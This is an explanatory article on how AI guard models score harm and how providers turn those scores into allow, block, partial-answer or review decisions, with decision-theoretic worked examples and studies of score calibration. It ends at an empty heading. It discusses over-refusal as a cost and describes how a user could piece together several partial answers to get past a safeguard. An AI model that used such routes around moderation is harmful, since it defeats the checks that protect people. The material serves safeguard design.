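# Graded harm scores and binary refusal in deployed AI moderation

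## What a moderation score measures and what a system can do with it

AI moderation means checking what people ask an AI system, and what the system answers, against a policy on harmful content. Companies that run chatbots or sell access to language models do most of this checking with software, which usually produces an estimate on a scale, such as a probability, a level from 0 to 7, or one of three labels. Very often, however, the system can only allow or block. This raises the questions of how much useful information is lost when the estimate is reduced to two actions, and whether an intermediate response, such as a partial answer or human review, would work better than a refusal.

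Providers train the main model to decline harmful requests, and they add a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat the guard model as a supplement to safety training because it can enforce a policy without changing the main model, while safety training takes a lot of human data and complicated procedures.

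### One ambiguous request

A worried parent, a crime novelist or someone planning an assault could ask, "What can be mixed into a drink to make someone pass out?" NVIDIA's *Aegis AI Content Safety LlamaGuard Defensive 1.0*, the documentation for one of the company's guard models, uses this question in a worked example. The example includes an answer naming alcohol, illegal drugs and chloroform, and the guard model's verdict is "unsafe", with a code for controlled substances.

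In a full deployment, a guard model first scores the user's prompt. If the prompt gets through, the main model writes an answer. The guard model then scores the answer, and a rule that the developer wrote turns the scores into an action. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which gives instructions for the Llama Guard models, specifies that the check on a user's message must leave out the answer, while the check on an answer must include the user's message because it supplies context.

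Companies arrange the steps differently. OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* describes a service that returns the generated text together with scores for the prompt and the answer. The main model writes its answer whatever the scores are, and the developer is supposed to check them before showing the answer to anyone. When the answer streams word by word, the scores arrive only at the end. Anthropic's classifiers work during the stream, and its *Handle streaming refusals* describes answers that stop partway when a classifier detects a likely violation.

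Scoring the prompt and the answer separately is useful because a dangerous prompt can get a harmless answer. In a later NVIDIA guide, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), a user writing in Hindi asks for help getting an AK-47 for self-defence, and the assistant declines and suggests pepper spray, a personal alarm or a self-defence class. The guard model rates the prompt unsafe and the answer safe.

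An answer can also be more severe than its prompt, though this is rare. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had annotators at Microsoft rate 1,250 prompts and their answers separately on a four-level severity scale, with content filters switched off. About 61% of the answers were less severe than the prompt and 3% (40 answers) were more severe. Of those 40, 32 followed prompts that the annotators had rated safe. A system that checked answers only after a harmful prompt would have missed those 32, out of 141 harmful answers in all, and about seven in eight of the answers it did check would have been harmless. Of the 32 missed answers, 29 were at the lowest harmful level and none were at the highest. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and level, so these percentages do not estimate rates in ordinary traffic.

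### A learned refusal and an imposed block

Someone who asks the drink question and gets nothing back may not be able to tell which of the two safeguards was responsible. Developers can see more, because their software receives a different response for each of the three forms of refusal that Anthropic lists. When a classifier interrupts the answer, the software receives a status field reading "refusal". When the input fails a validation check, the software receives an error code. When the model itself declines, the software receives ordinary text that can be identified as a refusal only by its meaning.

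A classifier only produces a score, and a separate rule determines the response. The rule switches from one response to another at a threshold score, which a developer can move. A learned refusal has no threshold to move, so changing it usually means retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. But a model that has learned to refuse can also learn to give a graded response, such as answering only part of a question.

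The two safeguards can also interfere with each other. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. Some guard models therefore detect refusals as a separate task. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) labels an answer "safe" whenever it detects a refusal, whatever the safety score was.

### Severity and confidence

Suppose a classifier gives two messages a score of 0.6. One is probably an insult, though it might be banter between friends. The other asks about chemicals in a way that could concern a weapon or a school laboratory. The classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to content violating a policy, is the same for both. If the classifier is calibrated, about 60% of the items it scores 0.6 are violations. But the two messages differ greatly in severity, which is how bad the harm would be if the content or request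 were harmful. Letting a real insult through would briefly upset someone, while letting a real weapons request through could kill people.

The sensible responses therefore differ. The insult might pass, perhaps with a note. The weapons question might get a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, or go to a human reviewer. A single cut-off of 0.5 blocks both, and a cut-off of 0.7 lets both through. Decision theory can address how much harm a single threshold does, but the problem starts earlier, because the score contains only half of the information the decision needs.

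Google's documentation distinguishes the probability that content is unsafe from the severity of the harm. *Safety settings*, written for Google's Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, but the second describes worse violence. The Gemini service covered there blocks content based on probability alone. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, for business customers, describes separate scores for probability and severity, each running from 0.0 to 1.0 and sorted into four levels from negligible to high. Either score can be high while the other is low. Google Cloud uses both scores to block content by default, but also offers a method that uses only probability.

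### What the main services return

OpenAI's moderation service returns thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one per category. OpenAI defines each score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. The 0.38 indicates low confidence that the image is graphic, not that the image is somewhat graphic.

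The category names reflect some differences in severity. For example, "illicit" covers advice on shoplifting, while "illicit/violent" adds violence or getting hold of a weapon. But the service also returns a single yes-or-no value, which OpenAI defines as true if any category is flagged, and a developer who reads only that value loses the distinction. OpenAI recommends starting with the yes-or-no value and using the scores for routing, logs and review queues. It calls the scores signals for a policy, "not … an automatic blocking decision", and warns that developers may need to recalibrate their own thresholds when the underlying model is upgraded.

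Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety measures how serious the consequences of showing content would be. *Harm categories* defines levels from 0 to 7 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. On the violence scale, "Some people just need to be slapped" is a 3, a claim that abuse victims deserve to be hit is a 4, and a threat to blow up a hospital is a 7. A developer cannot determine the classifier's confidence from the level alone.

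The service can merge neighbouring levels to reduce the eight to four, and according to Microsoft's *Text Operations*, developers get four by default. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* names them safe, low, medium and high, and says that developers choose a threshold for each category. For models that customers take from Microsoft's catalogue and run on its servers, Microsoft's *Model catalog content safety* gives the default threshold for text as medium and above. At that setting, the remark about slapping passes, while the bomb threat and the remark about abuse victims are blocked in the same way.

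Llama Guard, Meta's open guard model, must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its output. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories, which range from defamation to weapons of mass destruction. The model also has a graded score, which developers don't see if they read only the text. In Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, this score is the probability that the model gives to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its output. It measures the model's confidence, not the severity of the harm, so a probable defamation and a probable nerve-agent request can have the same score.

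GLiGuard makes more estimates but produces the same two labels, safe and unsafe. It predicts whether a text is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves, and which of 11 tricks for evading safeguards it uses, with a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the last two. It then combines the results using hard rules. If it predicts any kind of harm for a prompt, it labels the prompt unsafe, even if its safety prediction was "safe".

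### How a middle label disappears

Whether a verdict is an error depends on the policy. A false positive is a flag on content the policy allows, and a false negative is a pass for content it forbids. Over-refusal means refusing a request the policy allows. A false positive leads to over-refusal only if the system's rule is to refuse when content is flagged, and a main model can also over-refuse when nothing has been flagged.

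Researchers usually compress a guard model's errors into one figure, the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

All of this assumes that each item has a right answer, but people disagree about the right answer for something like the drink question. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) let their annotators at NVIDIA label such exchanges "Needs Caution", so that an ambiguous request would not have to count as unsafe and be blocked. The annotators used the label 3,461 times, more often than any of the specific harm labels.

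The team trained two versions of a guard model based on Llama Guard, and both return only "safe" or "unsafe". They changed every "Needs Caution" label to "unsafe" for the Defensive version and to "safe" for the Permissive version. The developer therefore decides how to treat the middle category once, when picking a version, and that decision applies to every ambiguous request from every user.

| Test set | F1, Defensive | F1, Permissive |
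|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat (real user conversations) | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Aegis test set | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The two versions rank items almost equally well. Their areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure that covers all possible thresholds, differ by at most 0.004 on each of the three sets. The versions differ in where the line between safe and unsafe falls, and which one looks better depends on how the test's builders labelled the ambiguous items. The Aegis test set has 148 ambiguous items out of 1,199, and *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) reports that evaluations always count them as unsafe, which gives the Defensive version an advantage. The choice of version hardly mattered on 100 plainly dangerous prompts, of which the Defensive version caught all and the Permissive version caught 98.

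NVIDIA's 2025 guard model lists "Needs Caution" as one of 23 unsafe categories, so it labels content flagged for caution "unsafe". A developer can still see that caution was the reason for the flag and could write a special rule for it.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) uses three output labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. It calls these severity levels, but defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application is judging it. That is closer to disagreement than to moderate harm, which fits how the team made the label. They trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flagged more than the other, and marked an item controversial when the two conflicted. A request for something catastrophic could therefore be labelled controversial if its wording were vague enough.

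For testing, the three labels are reduced to two by counting controversial items as either unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, the largest model's F1 score is 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis prompts, it is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each test set, while using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86. A developer with a new stream of users has no correct labels for choosing the better mode, so the lower figure is probably the fairer guide, unless the developer already knows which policy applies. The developer can also keep all three labels and handle controversial items separately.

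### The possible responses

There are more responses to choose from than most score formats suggest. From the most permissive to the most severe, with the drink question as the example:

1. **Full answer.** The system answers what the user asked.
2. **Answer with a warning.** The content is the same, with a notice about the danger or the law.
3. **Partial answer.** The system gives general information and withholds the detail that could enable harm. It might explain how to recognise a spiked drink and leave out substances and doses. The policy for NVIDIA's Defensive model draws this kind of line for drugs: general information on how people manufacture them is acceptable, step-by-step instructions are not.
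4. **Fallback.** The system passes the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's guide tells developers how to retry a refused request this way.
5. **Refusal with explanation.** The system declines, gives the reason and points to something useful, such as a poison-control line. Hu and colleagues gave refusals of this kind their top mark for relevance and generic ones the lowest.
6. **Hard refusal.** The system declines and gives nothing of use.
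7. **Escalation.** The case goes to a human reviewer, or to an outside party such as the police.
8. **Account action.** The provider warns, restricts or closes the user's account.

Escalation and account action don't fit neatly on this scale, because they can accompany any of the other six. A user might get a full answer while a copy of the exchange waits in a review queue. They also affect more than a single request. OpenAI suggests intervening with accounts that submit flagged content, and a toxicologist who asks about sedatives every working day will accumulate many flags, even if each one was reasonable on its own.

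## What decision theory says a single threshold loses

A moderation system has to respond before anyone knows whether a request is harmful. Decision theory handles this by assigning each response a loss under each possible outcome and weighting those losses by probability. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the usual rule for classifiers, which is to predict the class with the lowest expected loss. A moderation system can use the same rule to choose between responses.

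### Two responses

Call the probability that a request is harmful *p*. Suppose the system can only allow or block, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking a harmless request (a false positive) costs $c_{FP}$, and allowing a harmful one (a false negative) costs $c_{FN}$. The expected cost of allowing is $p\,c_{FN}$ and the expected cost of blocking is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Blocking is cheaper when the second is smaller than the first, which rearranges to

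$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Suppose allowing a harmful request incurs a loss of 100 and blocking a harmless one incurs a loss of 10. The threshold for blocking is then 10/110, or about 0.091. The system should block requests that score just above it, even though about ten in eleven of them are harmless.

The formula also works in reverse, because any threshold implies how bad one mistake is relative to the other. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad. A threshold of 0.7 implies that blocking a harmless request is more than twice as bad as letting a harmful one through, which is defensible for insults but hard to defend for weapons. Many classifiers use 0.5 because it is the default. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, describes this default as "most likely not optimal" in an example where one kind of mistake is worse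 than the other.

Now suppose that the score is calibrated and that the developer knows the costs, which are the same for every request. Reducing the score to "allow" or "block" then loses nothing, because the expected costs depend on the request only through *p*, and the best response depends only on which side of the threshold *p* falls. A request at 0.10 and a request at 0.99 should get the same response. Making finer distinctions with the same score would not improve the decisions, though a better classifier would.

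This supports simple block-or-allow systems, but only if the scores are calibrated, only two responses exist, severity doesn't vary, and whoever picks the response can see the score. Whether real scores are calibrated is an empirical question.

### A third response

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system with a third option, declining to classify an item, and showed how its error and rejection rates are related. "Reject" here means declining to decide, not refusing a user. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits Chow with the version that assigns losses to mistakes and abstentions, in which the classifier abstains when that has a lower expected loss than guessing. In the simplest case, a mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of *d*. The classifier should then abstain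 whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds *d*. If *d* is 0.5 or more, it should never abstain, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

Human review is the closest thing to Chow's option in moderation, since a reviewer's time costs about the same whether or not the request is harmful. A partial answer, by contrast, is a final response, and the loss from it depends on who asked, but the arithmetic is the same.

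In the same illustrative example, suppose a partial answer has a loss of 15 if the request is harmful, because some of the general information helps the requester do harm, and a loss of 2 if the request is harmless, because the user gets less than they wanted. Its expected loss is $15p + 2(1-p)$, or $2 + 13p$.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Partial answer | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
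| 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 9.9 | Allow |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 9.5 | Partial answer |
| 0.091 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 9.1 | Partial answer |
| 0.20 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 8.0 | Partial answer |
| 0.50 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 | Block |
| 0.90 | 90.0 | 13.7 | 1.0 | Block |

The partial answer has a lower expected loss than allowing when $2 + 13p < 100p$, which means $p$ above about 0.023, and a lower expected loss than blocking when $2 + 13p < 10 - 10p$, which means $p$ below about 0.348. The gain is largest at the old threshold, where allowing and blocking both have an expected loss of 9.1 and the partial answer reduces it to 3.2.

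The two-response system lacked a sensible way to handle a request that is probably harmless but might not be. Using a threshold was not the problem, since the revised system uses two.

The table also shows that at a probability of 0.01, a partial answer has twice the expected loss of a full one. Most traffic on an ordinary chatbot probably sits at or below that level, so a model that always gave partial answers would do worse than one that never did. How much partial answers reduce a company's total loss depends on how many of its requests fall between 0.023 and 0.348.

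The same method can handle more responses, such as human review. Suppose a reviewer is always right and each review adds a loss of 3. The system should then allow requests with harm scores below 0.023, give a partial answer up to about 0.077, send cases to the reviewer up to 0.70, and block above that. Real reviewers make mistakes and keep users waiting, which increases the loss from review and narrows the range of scores where it is worth using.

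### When the middle response is worthless

Now suppose the partial answer gives away most of what a harmful user wanted, so that its loss is 85 instead of 15. At the old threshold, its expected loss is about 9.5, compared with 9.1 for either allowing or blocking. The better of those two responses has its highest expected loss at that threshold, so a partial answer that is worse there is worse everywhere, and the system should never use it.

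There is a general test. Write $d_H$ for the cost of the partial answer when the request is harmful and $d_B$ for its cost when the request is harmless. The partial answer is best for some range of probabilities only if

$$\frac{d_H}{c_{FN}} + \frac{d_B}{c_{FP}} < 1$$

The left-hand fraction is the share of the harm that the partial answer lets through. The right-hand fraction is the share of the loss from a refusal that the partial answer still imposes on a harmless user. The fractions add up to 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 in the original example and 1.05 with the leakier answer. The break-even value for $d_H$ is 80.

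A partial answer can therefore fail by being too vague as well as by leaking too much. If it leaves a legitimate user almost as badly off as a refusal would, $d_B$ approaches 10 and the range disappears in this case too. OpenAI's safe-completion method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the policy, in an attempt to keep both fractions small.

The range that the test guarantees may be too narrow to use. Suppose the harm is a thousand times worse, so that allowing a harmful request produces a loss of 100,000 and partially answering one produces a loss of 15,000. The shares still add up to 0.35, but the partial answer is now best only when the probability of harm lies between about 1 in 42,500 and 1 in 1,900. A moderation score is unlikely to distinguish those two probabilities. A request that looks even slightly suspicious is already above the upper limit, so blocking it has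 the lowest expected loss.

That is a decision-theoretic argument for hard refusal in the most dangerous categories, and it doesn't depend on simplicity or caution for its own sake. It assumes that the loss from blocking a harmless question is still only 10. If a refusal holds up a vaccine researcher's work and the loss is far larger, the range moves back up.

### Severity that varies

A single threshold also goes wrong when some harmful requests are much worse than others. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan summarised work in which he and Bianca Zadrozny observed that in many applications the seriousness of a mistake varies between examples, just as the probability does. A system that knows neither must estimate both.

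Suppose ten requests each have a 0.05 probability of being harmful. The loss from allowing a harmful request would be 20 for nine of them and 820 for the tenth. The average is 100, so a developer who knows only the average would use the threshold of 0.091 and allow all ten, for an expected loss of 50. A developer who knows the severity of each request would use a threshold of 0.333 for the nine and 0.012 for the tenth. This developer would allow the nine and block the tenth, for a total expected loss of 18.5. Both developers have the same probabilities and can only allow or block, so the reduction comes from knowing the severity of each request.

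Google Cloud provides both numbers this calculation needs, because it scores probability and severity separately. OpenAI's scores and Microsoft's levels each provide one. A developer without a severity score can partly make up for it by setting a different threshold for each category of harm, as long as severity doesn't vary much within a category.

### Labels passed on without their scores

When a guard model passes on only a label, the threshold behind it may have suited its designer's purposes, but the software that receives the label may have other responses available or serve users for whom errors have different consequences.

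Suppose a guard model gives two requests a probability of harm of 0.15 and 0.85, but passes on only the word "unsafe" for each. Software that has only the average probability for flagged requests, 0.5, would block both, with an average expected loss of 5.0. With the individual scores, it would give a partial answer to the first and block the second, reducing the average to 2.7. Developers lose the same information when they read only the text that Llama Guard writes, or only the yes-or-no value from OpenAI's moderation service.

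### Cutting a scale in two

Statisticians have studied a similar loss for decades, mostly in psychology and medicine, where researchers often split a measurement into two categories such as "high" and "low". Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the effect of splitting one of two correlated, normally distributed measurements at its mean. The correlation falls to about 80% of its true value, and the share of variance it accounts for falls to about 64% of what it was. In a study of 80 people with a true correlation of 0.30, the chance of detecting the relationship drops from 78% to 57%. With the original measurement, a study of only 50 people would have had the same 57% chance.

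Cohen put the typical loss at about 38% of the sample. It grows to about 55% if the cut is one standard deviation from the mean, and to about 60% if the researcher cuts both measurements at their means. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) reports a similar loss. Cutting a normally distributed measurement at the median keeps 65% of the efficiency of the full scale. For an exponential distribution, in which most values bunch near zero, only 48% remains. Moderation scores are probably closer to the exponential case, since most requests are harmless, but neither percentage is likely to carry over exactly.

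More importantly, these figures measure how well a researcher can detect a relationship, not how well a system responds to a request. Royston and colleagues accept that doctors often need two classes, such as treat and do not treat, and call this "necessary and sensible in clinical settings". They object to splitting the data before analysing it. This fits the result that a threshold applied at the moment of decision loses nothing when there are only two responses. It suggests that a company should apply the threshold as late as possible and keep the original score in its logs. A team that stores only flags will need more traffic to notice that a new version of its model has become riskier, or that one group of users gets more borderline scores than another.

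Keeping a few levels may be nearly as good as keeping the whole scale. Altman and Royston (2006) write in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that the loss of information with four or five groups "can be quite small". If the same holds for moderation, Microsoft loses little information by merging eight severity levels into four, and most of the loss comes afterwards, when the developer's threshold reduces the four levels to two.

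Some medical researchers try every possible cut-off and keep the one that gives the most impressive result. Royston and colleagues report that this produces false positive findings around 25–50% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%, and exaggerates the difference between the groups above and below the cut-off. In their data on 207 patients with liver disease, the "optimal" cut-off for age was 45 when they analysed age alone and 65 after they adjusted for other factors. A developer who tries many thresholds on one test set and keeps the one with the best F1 score runs a similar risk. The developer can avoid this search by making an honest guess at how bad each kind of error is and deriving the threshold from that, but this requires calibrated scores.

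### Proportionate remedies

Lawyers have had much the same argument about social media posts. In May 2019 a doctored video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, appear drunk. YouTube removed it, Twitter left it up, and Facebook left it up but warned people who were about to share it. Goldman (2021), a law professor, uses the episode in *Content Moderation Remedies* to question the assumption that a service must either remove a post or leave it alone. Goldman lists about three dozen remedies that services have used. The one most like a partial answer is editing out only the offending part of a post.

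Goldman treats severity and confidence as separate reasons for choosing a remedy. A service automatically removes content above a chosen severity on a scale from 0 to 100, and below that it matches milder remedies to the seriousness of the violation. It always removes some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery. Confidence matters because services often act on suspicion. A milder remedy does less damage than removal if the suspicion is wrong, leaves time for more facts to emerge, and gives less of a reward to people who file false complaints to silence someone. Goldman compares this to a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can grant before the case is proven and tailor to the hardship on each side.

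*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) places such remedies within a theory of rights. Courts in most constitutional democracies, though not in the United States, test whether limits on speech are proportionate. A limit must have a legitimate purpose, further that purpose, restrict speech no more than necessary, and be in proportion to the purpose's importance. In a system built on fixed categories, once a post falls in a forbidden category, anything short of removal looks like a "simple lack of conviction". Under proportionality, removal needs the most justification, because a milder response might have been enough.

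Douek's other theme is probability. Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, not counting spam and fake accounts. At that scale mistakes are certain, and the useful questions are how many to tolerate and which kind to prefer. When Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks in March 2020, its software blocked volunteers who were organising the sewing of masks for hospitals (a false positive, with cost $c_{FP}$), while some of the profiteers the ban targeted kept advertising (a false negative, with cost $c_{FN}$).

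Proportionality is a different test from expected cost, however. Douek declines to tie it to a formula or to quantified costs and benefits. It also favours the milder of two equally effective responses, whereas the cost rule favours neither until someone puts a number on the user's loss. Both authors also write about posts, where the interest at stake is that of a speaker whose words already exist. A chatbot's partial answer instead restricts what a user can find out. It is also easier to produce than an edited post, because the model can leave out the dangerous detail as it writes rather than cut it from someone else's text.

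### The case for fixed rules

Goldman, who wants more remedies, also explains why removal became the default. Regulators can describe it easily, and any service can carry it out. It stops the violation, and outsiders can measure and verify it. Choosing among several remedies takes longer. In Goldman's hypothetical example, a reviewer spends one minute on each case and another ten seconds choosing a remedy, which adds more than 15% to the work. Every extra choice is also another chance for two reviewers to treat the same violation differently, which is unfair to whoever gets the harsher treatment and weakens trust in the whole system. Douek reports a similar objection from critics of proportionality, who say that judging each case in context makes decisions less predictable and less uniform.

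Douek replies that certainty is valuable for what it brings and isn't worth having whatever the drawbacks, and that fixed categories haven't delivered much of it anyway. Facebook's ban on female nipples acquired exceptions for breastfeeding, childbirth, health and protest. At one time its hate speech rules protected white men but not Black children, because gender was a protected category and childhood wasn't. Douek also cites the legal scholar Vicki Jackson for the view that proportionality may lead to fewer serious errors even if categorical rules lead to fewer errors overall. The same distinction applies in the worked example, where a simple count treats all mistakes alike and the threshold moves only when someone weights them by seriousness.

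Part of this dispute goes away if we separate how many responses a system has from whether it follows a fixed rule or judges each case individually. A company could publish a rule with three responses and two thresholds and apply it to everyone in the same way. It would be about as predictable as a rule with one threshold. It would also soften an unfairness in the binary system, which gives a full answer to a user at 0.090 but refuses a user at 0.092. Goldman's extra ten seconds matter less too, because software can choose between responses almost instantly.

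The argument about audits is harder to answer. Anyone can see whether a chatbot refused, but an auditor needs to know the subject to judge whether a partial answer withheld the right detail, and has to repeat the check for each topic and each new version of the model. The model may also withhold different details from two people who ask the same thing in different words. A company that can't check its partial answers doesn't know whether the loss from them is 15 or 85. In a field where 85 would be a disaster, it has good reason to prefer refusal, which it can check.

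### Partial answers that add up

The worked example treats each request as a separate event, but a determined user can ask more than once. Several partial answers might each look harmless but be more useful together than any one of them alone. In that case, the harm from giving a harmful user another partial answer depends on what the system has already told that user, and the figure of 15 is too low.

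If the true figure is 40, the partial answer is best only between about 0.032 and 0.167. At 60 the range narrows to between 0.048 and 0.118, and at 80 there is no such range. A hard refusal can be the better policy even where each partial answer would pass the test on its own, because it avoids most of this problem by leaving the user with nothing useful to combine. The problem is more serious for some subjects than others. Repeated partial answers add little if the general information is in any encyclopaedia and the withheld detail can't be worked out from it.

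A system can become stricter as suspicious requests build up. Goldman discusses such a model by the criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher penalties only when milder ones fail. Goldman points out that this works only if the two sides keep dealing with each other. It fails against people who want to do harm once and leave, or who can come back under a new identity.

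Detecting a pattern across requests requires a record of their scores. If a system with a threshold of 0.091 logs only labels, ten requests scored at 0.05 each would appear as ten identical "safe" entries, and nobody reading the log could see a pattern. With the scores, the system could detect the run and answer more cautiously, but it would also do so for a toxicologist with honest reasons to keep asking.

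## Tests of whether moderation scores track probability and severity

Weighing a refusal against its alternatives requires a calibrated probability that a request is harmful and an estimate of how bad the harm would be. Researchers have tested moderation scores for both and found that most guard models are overconfident and that their probabilities are a poor guide to severity. A model trained on severity labels does better, although people and models often disagree about what those labels should be.

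### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They run a guard model on labelled items and record its confidence in whichever label it chose, so an item with a 0.1 probability of being unsafe counts as a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.9. They then sort the items into *M* bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

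$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the total number of items, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share of correct verdicts in the bin, and conf is its average confidence.

Suppose a model judges 100 messages. On 60 of them its confidence averages 0.95, but it is right only 48 times, or 80%. On the other 40 its confidence averages 0.65 and it is right 26 times, or 65%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

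A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If half the messages in a test are harmful, a model that labels every message "safe" with a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. ECE also averages over all items, while a system that blocks messages scoring above 0.091 depends on accurate scores near that threshold. A model could be well calibrated on the many plainly harmless messages and badly wrong near the threshold.

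### Overconfident guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine open guard models on 12 public test sets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on answers (MD-Judge). An ECE above 10% usually counts as poor. Most of the errors were from overconfidence. On one test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The team left out commercial moderation services because outsiders cannot simply read their scores as probabilities.

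Calibration varied widely around these averages. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on harmful prompts from the HarmBench test. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, WildGuard's labels were mostly right (an F1 score of 92.8), but its probabilities were far off (an ECE of 34.9%). Calibration also depended on which model had written the answer. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. A company that replaces its main model may therefore need to retest its guard model.

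### What recalibration can repair

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant *T* before turning them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. With *T* = 5, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.71 and 0.01 becomes 0.29. The items stay in the same order and none crosses 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 behaves as before. Responses can change at other thresholds. In the earlier worked example, where the system gives partial answers between 0.023 and 0.348, the request that moved from 0.01 to 0.29 would now get a partial answer instead of a full one.

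Liu and colleagues chose *T* on one small set of prompts and applied it to all the other test sets, reasoning that developers often have no labelled sample of their own traffic. The average ECE on answers fell for eight of the nine models, but never by more than 3.3 percentage points. It rose for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated.

They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. The developer gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the result as the model's built-in bias. NVIDIA's Defensive model gave the space a 29.4% probability of being safe, and WildGuard gave it 99.5%. Dividing later probabilities by these figures raises the Defensive model's probability that a text is safe and sharply lowers WildGuard's. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change a verdict. On prompts, it lowered ECE for five of the six models,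 by at most 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On answers, it raised ECE for seven of the nine models. Neither method brought any model's average ECE below 10%.

Choosing *T* on labelled data similar to the test data helps much more. In *Safety-Flag*, Yibo Hu (2026) pooled items from seven test sets, chose *T* on half of the data and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 across six general-purpose language models. The best values of *T* ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six had been overconfident. These were not guard models, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results, but the main reason is probably that the data used to choose *T* matched the test data more closely.

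Even then, the repair works only if the traffic has about the same mix of harmful and harmless requests as the test. Half of the items in *Safety-Flag* are harmful. If only 1% of a chatbot's requests are harmful, and the requests otherwise resemble the test items, then by Bayes' rule a calibrated score of 0.71 on the test corresponds to a probability of about 0.025. In the worked example, the system should block at 0.71 and give a partial answer at 0.025. A developer can correct for this only with a reasonable estimate of how much of the traffic is harmful.

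### Newer guard models

Calibration has not clearly improved with newer releases. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models on seven test sets and found average expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 8.8% to 25.8%. Llama Guard 4 had an ECE of 12.7%, worse than Llama Guard 3's 9.5%, and the largest Qwen3Guard model had 13.8%. The team's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest ECE. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two.

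On OpenAI's moderation data, Liu and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues found 7.1%, so small differences between studies mean little.

Some recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which tends to make the verdict more accurate but the score less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested a trained safety classifier with and without reasoning. With the threshold set to wrongly flag at most 1% of safe items, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushed the scores to the extremes, so mistakes looked as certain as correct verdicts. In one case, a different model's estimate of the probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during reasoning. Combining the scores from both modes recovered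 most of the benefits of each.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a more extreme result for another reasoning guard model, which put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. A developer who wanted to give partial answers to requests with uncertain, mid-range scores would find almost none. The paper's own guard model, which gives a score without reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. This result covers only one model on one family of tests, but it suggests that poor calibration isn't inevitable.

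### Three measures that often disagree

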